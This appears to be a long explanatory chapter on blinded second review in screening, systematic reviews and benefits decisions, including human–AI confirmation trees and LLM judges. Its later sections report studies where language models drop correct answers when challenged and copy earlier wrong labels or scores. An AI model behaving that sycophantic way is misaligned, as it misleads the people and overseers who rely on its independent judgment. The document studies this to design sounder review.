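The largest test of blinding comes from breast screening. Many European programmes have two readers examine every mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Cooper and colleagues analysed screens of 1,119,191 women from 43 English centres. In about a third of cases, the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. Whenever the two disagreed, a third reader or a group decided, a step known as arbitration.

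Second readers did copy some recalls. Among women attending their first screening, second readers recalled 74.7% of those the first reader had recalled when they could see that decision, and 69.8% when they could not. They recalled about 2.3% of the women the first reader had not recalled, whether or not they could see the decision. Nearly all screens are clear, so perhaps seeing a colleague's "clear" adds little to what a reader already expects.

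Copied recalls skip arbitration, because the two readers appear to agree. The outcomes after arbitration fit this explanation:

| | First decision hidden | First decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |

The difference in cancers found could be due to chance. The other two differences are statistically significant, but blinding may not explain all of either. First readers also recalled fewer women in the blinded cases (5.09% against 5.35%), although they had no earlier decision to copy in either group. The centres that used blinding may have had better readers or different patients. Cooper and colleagues found a similar drop in recalls within six centres that used both methods, so differences between centres are less likely to explain the whole drop.

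A Dutch study had a stronger design, because the programme switched between blinded and unblinded reading every month. The programme also recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Blinding raised the share of cancers caught from about 76% to 83%, but it also raised false alarms from 2.2% to 2.6% of all women screened. The apparent benefit was fewer unnecessary recalls in England and more cancers caught in the Netherlands. Blinding reveals more disagreements, and the benefit to an office depends on how it settles them.

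The same tradeoff appears when a blinded second reader is added to a single reader. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch screens. First readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. Second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. The second reader therefore increased the number of cancers found by 13%, but with more than seven recalls for each additional cancer, compared with fewer than five per cancer for the first reader.

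Not every study has found that copying does harm. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 screens from the north-east of Scotland, where second readers start blind but can choose to open the first opinion. Pairs agreed more when the first reader was more experienced, but pairs that agreed more did not find significantly fewer cancers. However, the service had only 11 readers, and the researchers could not tell who had opened the first opinion. They also did not count cancers that appeared between screenings, which is where missed cases would show up.

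### Dual screening in systematic reviews

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which aim to gather every relevant study on a question, use a similar safeguard. Two people independently read the titles and abstracts from a search and decide which studies to keep. Researchers often also work in pairs on data extraction, which means copying the results out of each study.

*Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* reports Gartlehner and colleagues' randomised trial of abstract screening. Single screeners missed 13.4% of the relevant studies, and pairs missed 2.5%. If a pair misses a study only when both people reject it, these figures imply a correlation of just 0.06 between the two people's errors. The trial's margin of error for pairs is also consistent with a correlation of 0 or above 0.25. Even so, most of the single screeners' errors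 seem to have been lapses that another person would not repeat, the kind of error a second reviewer catches best.

The benefit varies greatly between projects. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) pooled earlier comparisons and found that a single screener missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range of 0 to 58%. In one study reported in *Paper 2*, a guide to conducting reviews quickly, experienced screeners missed 3% and less experienced ones 6%.

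Missing a study doesn't always change a systematic review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites one project in which single screening left the conclusions unchanged and another in which it changed them substantially in three of six cases. A benefits office's errors are less likely to be harmless, because each wrong refusal affects an applicant regardless of how other applications are decided.

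### The cost of a second reading

The obvious objection to adding a second reviewer is that two people do work that one could do. In systematic reviews, single screening saves about 60% of the time, so dual screening takes about two and a half times as long.

In the housing example, the first official spent 27 minutes on her initial judgment. At that rate, a second reading of 100 files takes 45 hours. If both officials have error rates of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the second would be right on 11.2 of the 20 files that the first got wrong. The office would therefore spend about four hours of reading for each error it exposed, plus the time to settle about 22 disagreements across the 100 files. That may be worthwhile for a decision that could leave someone homeless, but not for one about a parking permit.

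Unless the law requires two people, an office can save time by choosing which files get a second reading. The FBI reserves blind verification mainly for conclusions that rest on a single print, where it considers the risk of error highest. *Paper 2* recommends that a second screener check all the studies the first excluded, if time allows, because wrongly excluding a study can bias the review. The benefits office could similarly send every refusal to a second official. If the first official refused 30 of 100 files, the office might add 15 approvals so that the second could not assume every file had been refused. The second official would then read 45 files instead of 100.

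### Less care and lost context

Two reviewers may each take less care because they know someone else is checking. None of the studies above measured this directly, and knowing about the other check could instead make reviewers more careful. The Inspector General suggested that colleagues may have rarely disagreed with FBI examiners because the examiners worked cautiously, knowing that a colleague would check every match.

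If both officials became more careless and their error rates rose from 20% to 25%, with the correlation still at 0.3, then by the formula both would be wrong on 11.9% of files. The benefit would disappear only if their error rates reached about 36%, when both would be wrong as often as one careful official working alone. But they would also disagree more often as their error rates rose, and someone would have to settle those files.

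Blinding discourages some kinds of carelessness. An official who can't see a colleague's verdict can't copy it, and his own verdict stays on record under his name. If the office tracks each official's errors separately, neither can shift blame to the other. A second signature doesn't offer this protection, because it looks the same whether the signer read the file carefully or never opened it.

Masking may remove context that the second official needs. Suppose the first official telephoned the applicant and learned that the 6,000 euros had arrived in a different account. If that fact is only in her notes, which the office hides, the second official will decide without it. To prevent this, the first official should record facts separately from opinions. She should put a dated record of what the applicant said in the file, where both officials can read it, and keep opinions such as "I think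 she is telling the truth" in her notes.

Inexperienced reviewers may also learn from seeing a colleague's answer, which is why de Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could start as unblinded second readers. But a trainee can learn as much by seeing the answer after recording her own, and she will also know whether she would have reached it without help. Sequential unmasking follows the same principle by giving the reviewer relevant information only after she has judged the more basic evidence.

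## Settling disagreements between reviewers

Once both entries are locked, the office may have two different verdicts on the same housing application. Suppose the first official wrote "qualifies" and cited the letter on page 31, while the second missed the letter and wrote "does not qualify". The office needs a rule for turning these into one decision, and it should choose that rule in advance, because a manager who chooses it after seeing the verdicts can also choose the outcome.

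The two officials could discuss the file until they agree. The office could instead ask a tie-breaker to read it blind and cast a deciding vote, or ask a senior adjudicator to read the file along with both officials' entries. Or it could let either official block a refusal, so that the applicant gets support unless both would refuse.

### Which errors each rule favours

Suppose each official is wrong on 20% of files and their errors are unrelated. The 20% figure is invented, as are the success rates for the tie-breaker and the adjudicator.

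| Rule | Wrong refusals per 100 applicants who qualify | Wrong approvals per 100 who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Either official can block a refusal | 4 | 36 |
| Either official can block an approval | 36 | 4 |
| Blind tie-breaker, right on 80% of disputes | 10 | 10 |
| Senior adjudicator, right on 90% of disputes | 7 | 7 |
| Discussion that the same official always wins | 20 | 20 |

A blocking rule lets the office choose which error to avoid, but it leads to many more errors of the other kind. A tie-breaker or adjudicator does not automatically favour either error, though that person may lean towards refusal or approval. Discussion favours the more forceful official's view, and if that official always wins, the second reading achieves nothing.

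Most of the evidence on these rules comes from breast screening. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2017), in *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*, examined 26 papers and found no support for the common belief that a panel misses fewer cancers than a single arbitrator. In an experiment with test cases, consensus led to more referrals than arbitration (73.8% against 52.7%). In an older study, consensus led to fewer recalls and arbitration found more cancers. Hackney and colleagues also describe discussions in which one reader dominates, or people change their judgment to match what they think the others want to hear. For this reason, one research team kept its readers from discussing disputed cases.

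Discussion can also change very little. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, studied 106,093 Dutch screens in which two radiologists discussed any disagreement. The radiologists would have referred 1,448 women after discussion, and 1,473 if they had referred every woman either of them flagged. Sensitivity was almost the same, at 68.6% and 68.8% respectively. But a woman was still referred if one radiologist insisted after the discussion, so the protocol was in effect a blocking rule with discussion added.

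### What a third opinion can and cannot do

A third reader who sees only disputed cases cannot find anything that both earlier readers missed. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) says that an arbitrator in screening can therefore raise specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) but not sensitivity. The guidance, which rests on expert opinion, recommends choosing arbitrators for their experience and decision-making skills, not their profession.

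Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured the trade-off when AI replaces the second human reader. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres to compare the original pairs of human readers with pairs made up of the first human reader and an AI system from Google. Two experienced readers then settled the disagreements together. They looked at the images before seeing the earlier opinions, so they worked much like a senior adjudicator who sees both files.

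| | Cancers flagged | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans, recall if either flags | 55.7% | 91.3% |
| Two humans, after arbitration | 48.0% | 96.5% |
| Human and AI, recall if either flags | 65.4% | 88.2% |
| Human and AI, after arbitration | 49.2% | 96.8% |

The percentages for cancers look low because they include cancers that doctors diagnosed up to 39 months after the screen. For the human and AI pairs, arbitration spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall but cancelled the recall of about 117 women with cancer, a ratio of about 33 to 1. Arbitration also reduced the AI's lead in cancers flagged from almost ten percentage points to about one.

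The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. The researchers could check the AI's marks in 84 of these cases. In 36 of them, the AI had not marked the cancer correctly, so the arbitrators had some reason to doubt it. In 24 others, it had marked only the cancer. The arbitrators correctly overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had recalled a healthy woman.

An office can use different rules for different disputes. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues found in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader* that arbitrating only the disputes over low-suspicion findings would reduce recalls without lowering sensitivity. A benefits office could similarly block a refusal when one reviewer is confident that the applicant qualifies and cites a page as evidence, and send less certain disagreements to a third official.

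The third official, who breaks the tie, could work blind or see both entries. A blind verdict is independent, but counting votes ignores the reasons behind them. If the scan of page 31 is faint, the third official may miss the letter there, as the second did. The office would then refuse the applicant by two votes to one, even though the first official had noted the page that settles the matter. A third official who saw both entries would turn to page 31, but might also defer to whichever colleague was more senior.

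Seeing both entries is therefore most useful when reviewers disagree about a fact that someone can look up. The tie-breaker's independence matters more when the disagreement is about a judgment, such as how suspicious a shadow looks. An office could get some of both benefits by having the tie-breaker record a verdict before seeing the two entries, then allowing a change only for a reason found in the file, though none of these studies tested that combination.

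### The hybrid confirmation tree

Dual blind review needs two people for every file. The hybrid confirmation tree needs a second person only for some, because the AI model acts as one of the first two reviewers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, describe the procedure:

1. A person and the AI judge the case independently.
2. If they agree, their shared verdict is final.
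3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that verdict is final.

In the benefits office, the software would compare the model's recommendation with the first official's locked entry. It should not use her revised entry, because any disagreement she dropped after seeing the recommendation would then never reach the tie-breaker.

Let pH be the probability that a person is right and pAI the probability that the AI is right. Assume there are two possible verdicts, everyone's errors are unrelated, and both people are equally accurate. The tree can then reach the right answer in three ways:

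- The first person and the AI are both right: pH·pAI
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tie-breaker is right: pH·(1 − pAI)·pH
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the tie-breaker is right: (1 − pH)·pAI·pH

Adding these gives the tree's accuracy:

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH²(1 − pAI) + (1 − pH)pAI·pH

One person always reads the case, and a second reads it only after a disagreement, so the expected number of people is:

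people per case = 1 + pH(1 − pAI) + (1 − pH)pAI

Take 1,000 invented files, officials who are right 80% of the time and a model that is right 85% of the time:

| First official | Model | Files | Next step | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 680 | Accept | 680 |
| Right | Wrong | 120 | Tie-breaker | 96 |
| Wrong | Right | 170 | Tie-breaker | 136 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | Accept | 0 |
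| Total | | 1,000 | 290 tie-breaks | 912 |

The tree gets 912 files right, compared with 800 for one official and 850 for the model. It uses an average of 1.29 officials per file. At 27 minutes a reading, the tie-breaks take about 130 hours, while a second reading of every file would take 450 hours.

### The errors nobody reviews

In 30 of those files, the official and the model make the same mistake, and the tree accepts it without a second look.

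When two human readers check each breast screen, settling their disagreements also can't catch the cancers that both miss. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 screens in Norway, where 911 women developed cancer between screenings. Both readers had cleared 735 of these women, or 80.7%, while a consensus meeting had discussed and cleared only 117. A better way of settling disagreements could not have helped the 735, though the readers may not have been wrong each time, since some of the cancers may not have been visible yet.

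Now suppose the official and the model are as accurate as before but are both wrong on 80 of the 1,000 files instead of 30, an error correlation of about 0.35. They are both right on 730 files and disagree on 190. If the tie-breaker still gets 80% of the disputes right, the total number of correct decisions falls to 730 + 152 = 882. The number of tie-breaks also falls by about a third.

Assuming that the tie-breaker is still 80% accurate is generous, because disputed files are probably harder than average and the two officials may share weaknesses. Berger and colleagues model this dependence by assuming that one reviewer copies another's verdict in a certain share of cases and judges the rest alone.

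If the two officials' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the tie-breaker would be right on 86% of the disputes where the first official was right, but only 56% of those where she was wrong. The tree's total would drop to 857, barely above the 850 that the model gets right alone.

### How the tree compares with advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the tree with the usual practice of giving a person the AI's advice. They used ten existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. Nobody in these studies had used the tree, so for each case the researchers took the AI's verdict and every possible pair of people who had judged the case without help, then worked out what the tree would have decided.

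On average across the ten datasets, the tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people with advice. Its estimated accuracy was higher in every dataset, though the difference was negligible for beer reviews. It needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases according to the paper's main results, but a supplementary table gives 20% for experts judging colonoscopy videos.

The size of the gain could depend on what "advice" meant, since some participants had already judged the cases themselves:

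| How people received the advice | Dataset | Tree's gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first, then saw the advice and could revise | Criminal rearrest | 5.8 |
| | Deepfake videos | 4.6 |
| | Skin cancer, 24 images | 4.7 |
| Judged all cases alone, then again with advice in a later round | Skin cancer, 196 images | 3.3 |
| | Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 |
| | Colonoscopy, non-experts | 1.1 |
| Had not judged the cases before seeing the advice | Hotel reviews | 6.6 |
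| | News headlines | 3.0 |
| | Book reviews | 2.2 |
| | Beer reviews | 0.3 |

In the first three datasets, reviewers judged before seeing advice, as in this protocol, and the tree still did better. Its advantage therefore doesn't come only from comparing it with advice-first review. The tasks differ too much to say whether judging first made the gap larger or smaller, and the estimate for the 24 skin images is very uncertain.

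The tie-breaker's accuracy matters a great deal. In the studies that tested the same people with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted participants into thirds by their unaided accuracy. The tree beat advice by 5.6 to 17 points when the tie-breaker came from the top third, depending on the first person's ability, but did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice when the tie-breaker came from the bottom third. An office should therefore have its most accurate officials break ties, which also reserves their time for disputed files.

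The tree fails when people have little skill at the task. The researchers compared it with advice that came with an explanation, and the tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. The three in which it did worse all involved spotting fake hotel reviews. On that task, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so a second person asked to settle a dispute would do little better than chance. By the formula, the tree would be right about 70% of the time, less often than the AI alone.

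### Why people got less from the advice

Under the tree, someone else solves the case when the first person and the AI disagree, whereas with advice the first person decides whether the AI is right. Berger and colleagues analyse that decision with signal detection theory, which researchers use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Here the signal is a correct recommendation.

The hit rate (HR) is the share of correct recommendations that people adopt when they had initially disagreed. The false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of wrong ones that they adopt. If people never change a verdict that matches the AI's, then:

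accuracy with advice = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)pAI·HR

Across the ten datasets, people adopted correct opposing advice in only 34% of cases and rejected wrong opposing advice in 80%, so the false-alarm rate was 20%. In four of the datasets, people had not judged first, so the researchers had to infer these rates by comparing separate groups. In the example of 1,000 files, the rates give 680 + 96 + 58 = 834 correct decisions.

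The tree's 912 can't fairly be compared with that 834, because it is based on the assumption that tie-breakers are right in 80% of disputes. In the datasets, tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of disputes where it was right, but rejected its verdict in only 47% of those where it was wrong. At these rates, the tree gets 680 + 121 + 56 = 857 files right (the match with the earlier 857 is a coincidence). This reduces its lead over advice from 78 files to 23.

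Two further measures separate skill from caution. Discrimination, written d′, is how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice. Response bias, written c, is their general reluctance to accept advice of either kind:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 34% becomes −0.41 and 20% becomes −0.84. The average rates therefore give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. A d′ of 0 would mean people accepted right and wrong advice equally often. A positive c means they leaned towards rejecting advice.

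With these measures, an office can estimate what it would gain from better discrimination or less reluctance:

| Officials in the 1,000-file example | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 34% | 20% | 834 |
| Same discrimination, no bias | 58% | 42% | 850 |
| Twice the discrimination, same bias | 42% | 15% | 854 |
| Twice the discrimination, no bias | 67% | 33% | 873 |

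Officials who lost their reluctance but judged advice no better would do only as well as the model alone. If they also became twice as good at telling right advice from wrong, they would beat the tree's 857 with only one official per file. However, nothing described so far reliably produces that much improvement.

The best remedy depends on whether people or the AI are more accurate. In the hotel-review task, people could have matched the tree just by accepting more advice. For book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so people would have had to get much better at telling good advice from bad to match the tree. The model correctly predicted whether the tree or advice would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

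### When the AI is wrong

When the AI was wrong, the tree did worse than advice by 11.89 percentage points and worse than people working alone by 17.19 points. It still beat advice overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and in those the tree did better by 10.4 points.

Nobody in the tree follows the AI's recommendation, because nobody sees it before judging, so the tree's gain is not a cure for automation bias. But the recommendation still counts as a vote, and when it is wrong, both people must be right to overrule it. Two officials who are each right 80% of the time will both be right on only 64% of files if their errors are unrelated.

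This matters if the office created the review mainly to catch wrong refusals. Take the earlier 100 recommended refusals, 90 right and 10 wrong. The office could use the tree, or it could let the first official's unaided "qualifies" block a refusal:

| | Wrong refusals that stand | Wrong approvals | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official can block | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

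The tree makes far fewer errors overall than blocking. Blocking would prevent 1.6 more wrong refusals but allow 14.4 more wrong approvals, so it is the better rule only if a wrong refusal does at least nine times as much harm as a wrong approval.

An office can also adjust the tree itself. Many models produce a probability, and the office can choose the threshold it must reach before the model recommends refusal. If the threshold is so high that the model never recommends refusal, the applicant is refused only if both officials would refuse. If it is so low that the model always recommends refusal, either official can refuse. Berger and colleagues found that thresholds between these extremes offer a range of compromises that a fixed two-person rule cannot.

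### Against a majority vote, and against the machine

The same paper compares the tree with a majority vote among three people, in which the third votes only if the first two disagree. If each official is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the vote decides 896 of 1,000 files correctly and uses an average of 2.32 officials per file. The tree decides 912 correctly and uses an average of 1.29 officials per file, which is 44% fewer.

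The researchers tested this on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The tree beat the majority vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It even beat majority votes among 15 people. The researchers picked the AI threshold that made the tree most accurate, which could have inflated its advantage, but the results held when they chose the threshold on some cases and tested it on others.

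One reason is that people tend to make the same mistakes. In five of the six datasets, people's verdicts agreed more with other people's than with the machine's, even after allowing for chance agreement. Replacing one person with a machine therefore added a more independent opinion, and usually a more accurate one.

But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets. *Confirmation trees*, the earlier paper that proposed the method, however, found the tree better than both the experts and the algorithm at diagnosing skin lesions.

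The formula helps explain when it does. The tree's verdict is the one that at least two of the three reviewers would give, so the AI's vote matters only when the two people would disagree:

accuracy = pH² + 2pH(1 − pH)·pAI

If officials are right 80% of the time and all errors are unrelated, the model alone beats the tree once the model's accuracy passes about 94%. If the officials' errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each other but are unrelated to the model's, that threshold falls to about 89%. Several of the AI systems in these papers are old. The headlines study used ChatGPT 3.5, and one set of forecasts came from a 2024 version of Claude. More accurate models would pass the threshold more often.

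### Whether to keep the humans

Berger and colleagues argue for keeping people in the decision even when the machine is more accurate. Laws such as the EU's AI Act call for human oversight in high-stakes uses, and people often want a human to make decisions that affect them deeply. In the tree, no verdict becomes final unless at least one person has reached it independently, which is stronger approval than signing off on a recommendation. Officials also keep judging cases unaided, which may help preserve their skills.

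The tree also limits the damage when the model fails. Suppose the rules change so that back payments are disregarded only in the first year, and the model, which nobody has updated, gets every affected file wrong. Two officials who know the new rule, and are each right 80% of the time, will outvote it on 64% of those files. The model's high average accuracy in earlier tests would not have revealed this problem.

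The argument against human involvement is that it also harms people. If the model alone would be right on 95% of files and the tree on 92%, keeping the officials causes 30 more wrong decisions per 1,000, some of which deny people housing support they are entitled to. Those applicants may care more about getting the right decision than about who made it. The office also pays for at least one reading of every file, and it could spend that money on better evidence or faster appeals instead.

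The disagreement depends largely on whether the model will be as accurate on the office's own files as it was in testing. Results from a benchmark, or from last year's applications under different rules, are weak grounds for removing the officials. If the model keeps outperforming the tree on recent files that the office has carefully settled, accuracy is no longer a reason to keep the tree. To keep it anyway, the office would need to justify the extra errors on grounds of law, public trust or protection against a sudden failure.

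## Using AI models as reviewers

In the hybrid confirmation tree, an AI model makes recommendations and people review them. An office could also have a second model review them, alongside or instead of an official. Many companies already use language models to score the output of other models, and researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge.

The protocol has the same steps for AI models as for human reviewers, but it fails at different ones. An office can hide a recommendation more completely from a model than from a human colleague. Getting a model to reconsider its answer sensibly is harder, because many models abandon correct answers when someone questions them.

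### Blinding a model

A language model produces its verdict from its context, which is all the text it receives with a request: the instructions, the file, any earlier messages and any search results. To blind the model, the office has to leave the recommendation out of that text. Telling the model to ignore the recommendation does not have the same effect.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested such instructions on Qwen2.5-7B and the larger GPT-4.1. They wrote 65 scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the scenario mentioned neither. The table gives the average distance between the two answers in log-odds. A distance of 3.85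 is enough to raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted copy of the scenario in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

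The instructions reduced some of the average bias for or against particular groups, but they moved individual answers further from the blind answers. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men at first, then favoured women when the researchers asked what it would have answered without knowing the applicant's gender.

A separate call to the model worked much better. When a model received the answer that a fresh copy of itself had given to the redacted scenario, it usually adopted that answer, and race and gender no longer had a significant effect. However, the models did not reliably redact the scenarios themselves. When GPT-4.1 was told to ignore race and gender, a third of the requests it wrote to its blind copy still contained gendered pronouns. An office should therefore have its software assemble the blind prompt.

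The models also sometimes overruled their blind copies. In a second experiment, where the models judged disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 followed the blind verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. This is a reason to save the blind verdict where no later call can replace it.

For the housing file, the first prompt should contain the forty pages and the eligibility rules, but not the scores, notes and summaries that the office also hides from its officials. Other models' opinions can mislead a reviewer too. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) cites research in which cues such as a majority opinion raised judges' scores for wrong mathematical solutions.

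Each file also needs a new conversation, because a model's earlier decisions could anchor its later ones. In *Cognitive Bias in High-Stakes Decision-Making with LLMs*, Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed a test for this. A model plays an admissions officer and sees the same students in different orders, with its previous decisions still in view.

An office can give a model the same file with and without the recommendation and see how far the recommendation moved the verdict in that case. It can't do this with an official, who would remember the file from the first reading.

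### What an earlier score does to an AI judge

The most direct test of anchoring in AI judges is in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026). Eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. There were five each of summaries, code reviews, pieces of creative writing and answers to factual questions. Another model had written them to be competent but not exceptional.

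Each judge graded every text under three conditions. In the first, it received only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In the second, the prompt also described the text as a revision. In the third, the prompt also included an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers had picked at random from scores below the pass mark. The text was the same in all three conditions, so the prior score carried no information about its quality. The researchers repeated each grading 100 times at each of four temperatures, settings that control how random a model's output is. This took 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 produced a usable score.

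The table compares the third condition with the first:

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of passes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Only Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear drop in score. The two increases in passes could be due to chance. Larger or more expensive judges were not reliably more resistant, since two of the commercial models had the largest shifts. The average shift was only −0.05 for code reviews, compared with around −0.3 for the other kinds of text.

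The revision label alone generally lowered scores less. On one piece of creative writing that the researchers examined closely, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 with the revision label, and 4.36 with both the label and the prior score. Whether that prior score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. The model seems to have reacted more to learning that the text had failed before than to the number itself, which is what swayed the German car dealers. But the prompt with the prior score also gave the attempt number, so the study can't show which part of that prompt caused the drop.

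In ordinary work, a low earlier score is some evidence that a text is poor, so a judge that gives it weight isn't necessarily making a mistake. But the judge's score is then no longer the independent second opinion the office wanted.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two simple remedies on GPT-4.1, using one of the summaries. With the ordinary prompt, the prior score lowered the grade by 0.43. Asking the model to assess each criterion step by step before grading made the drop larger, at 0.63. Warning it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision labels left the drop about the same, at 0.46.

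They also tested GPT-4.1 on a task closer to a benefits decision. A company's system had labelled 441 marketing campaign messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and 222 of its labels were wrong when compared with the correct labels people had given. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it worked blind and 23.0% when it knew only that it was re-evaluating a message, but about half as many, 11.3%, when it saw the system's wrong label.

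For the 219 messages the system had got right, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label and compared the result with its blind verdict:

| Prompt | Accuracy when blind | Accuracy with a wrong label | Right verdicts that changed to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 68.0% | 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

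The warning helped here, although it had failed on the summary, but it didn't fully protect the model's ability to correct errors. Of the 222 messages the system had got wrong, the warned model corrected 29.7% when blind and 22.5% when it saw the wrong label. The researchers recommend leaving out the earlier verdict wherever possible and testing any other remedy on the model and task in question.

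Other studies also suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model and the prompt. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that misleading labels barely changed judges' verdicts under its baseline prompt but strongly changed some models' verdicts under another. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were less prone to anchoring, and that conventional remedies did not work.

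### Asking a model whether it could be wrong

Considering the opposite is easy to turn into a prompt. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) proposes asking a model that question after it has answered, and gives three demonstrations with ChatGPT-4o.

In the first, the model had to match words with the names Sara and John. It gave Sara "home" and "children" and John "salary" and "office". When asked the follow-up question, it pointed out that it had followed gender stereotypes. In the second, it answered a medical question about an organ that doesn't exist, and noticed only afterwards that the disease appeared to be fictional. In the third, it described the "too much choice effect", the idea that more options make people less likely to choose or less happy with their choice. It mentioned the controversy over whether the effect is real only after the follow-up question. A large meta-analysis had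 found an average effect of almost zero.

Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and reports comparable results from three other companies' models. But the first answer was flawed in all three cases, so a model that replied "Yes, I could be wrong" to everything would have done just as well. The demonstrations therefore don't show whether the question helps a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

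Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, ran a better test of this with 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each answer, they challenged the model with "Are you sure?" or, separately, "You are wrong!" They counted both the wrong answers it fixed and the right answers it dropped:

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?" fixed | "Are you sure?" dropped | "You are wrong!" fixed | "You are wrong!" dropped |
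|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 | 72 | 11 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 14 |

The number of errors fixed ranged only from 6 to 18, while the number of right answers abandoned ranged from 2 to 93. GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers when asked a three-word question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed few answers after that question but abandoned many right ones when told it was wrong. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Under pushback, its two models gave up about 42% of their right answers and fixed 12% to 14% of their wrong ones.

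Whether a challenge is worth making depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Let p be its accuracy, a the share of right answers it abandons and f the share of wrong answers it fixes. Then:

accuracy after the challenge = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)f

Accuracy rises only if (1 − p)f is greater than pa. For a model that is right on 85% of files, f must be at least 5.7 times as large as a. If such a model responded to "Are you sure?" at Gemini 3 Pro's rates, its accuracy would rise to about 87%. At GPT-5.2's rates, it would fall to about 40%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less likely to abandon right answers, but a more accurate model also has more right answers that it could abandon.

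### Why evidence works better than a challenge

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) helps explain why these challenges fix so little. Tran tested small open models on short factual questions and picked out 81 that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and still got wrong when asked again. Asking three more times fixed two of them, and starting a new conversation fixed none. Stating the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

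Evidence had a similar effect if it contained the answer. In a test with one retrieved sentence per question, sentences that included the answer fixed 67% to 76% of these stubborn errors, while sentences without it fixed at most 12%. Sentences without the answer also turned correct answers into wrong ones, in the worst case 70% of a model's correct answers.

Models in Tran's experiments followed plausible wrong answers too. A recommendation gives the model a plausible answer, so a model that changes its verdict after seeing the recommendation may simply be repeating it.

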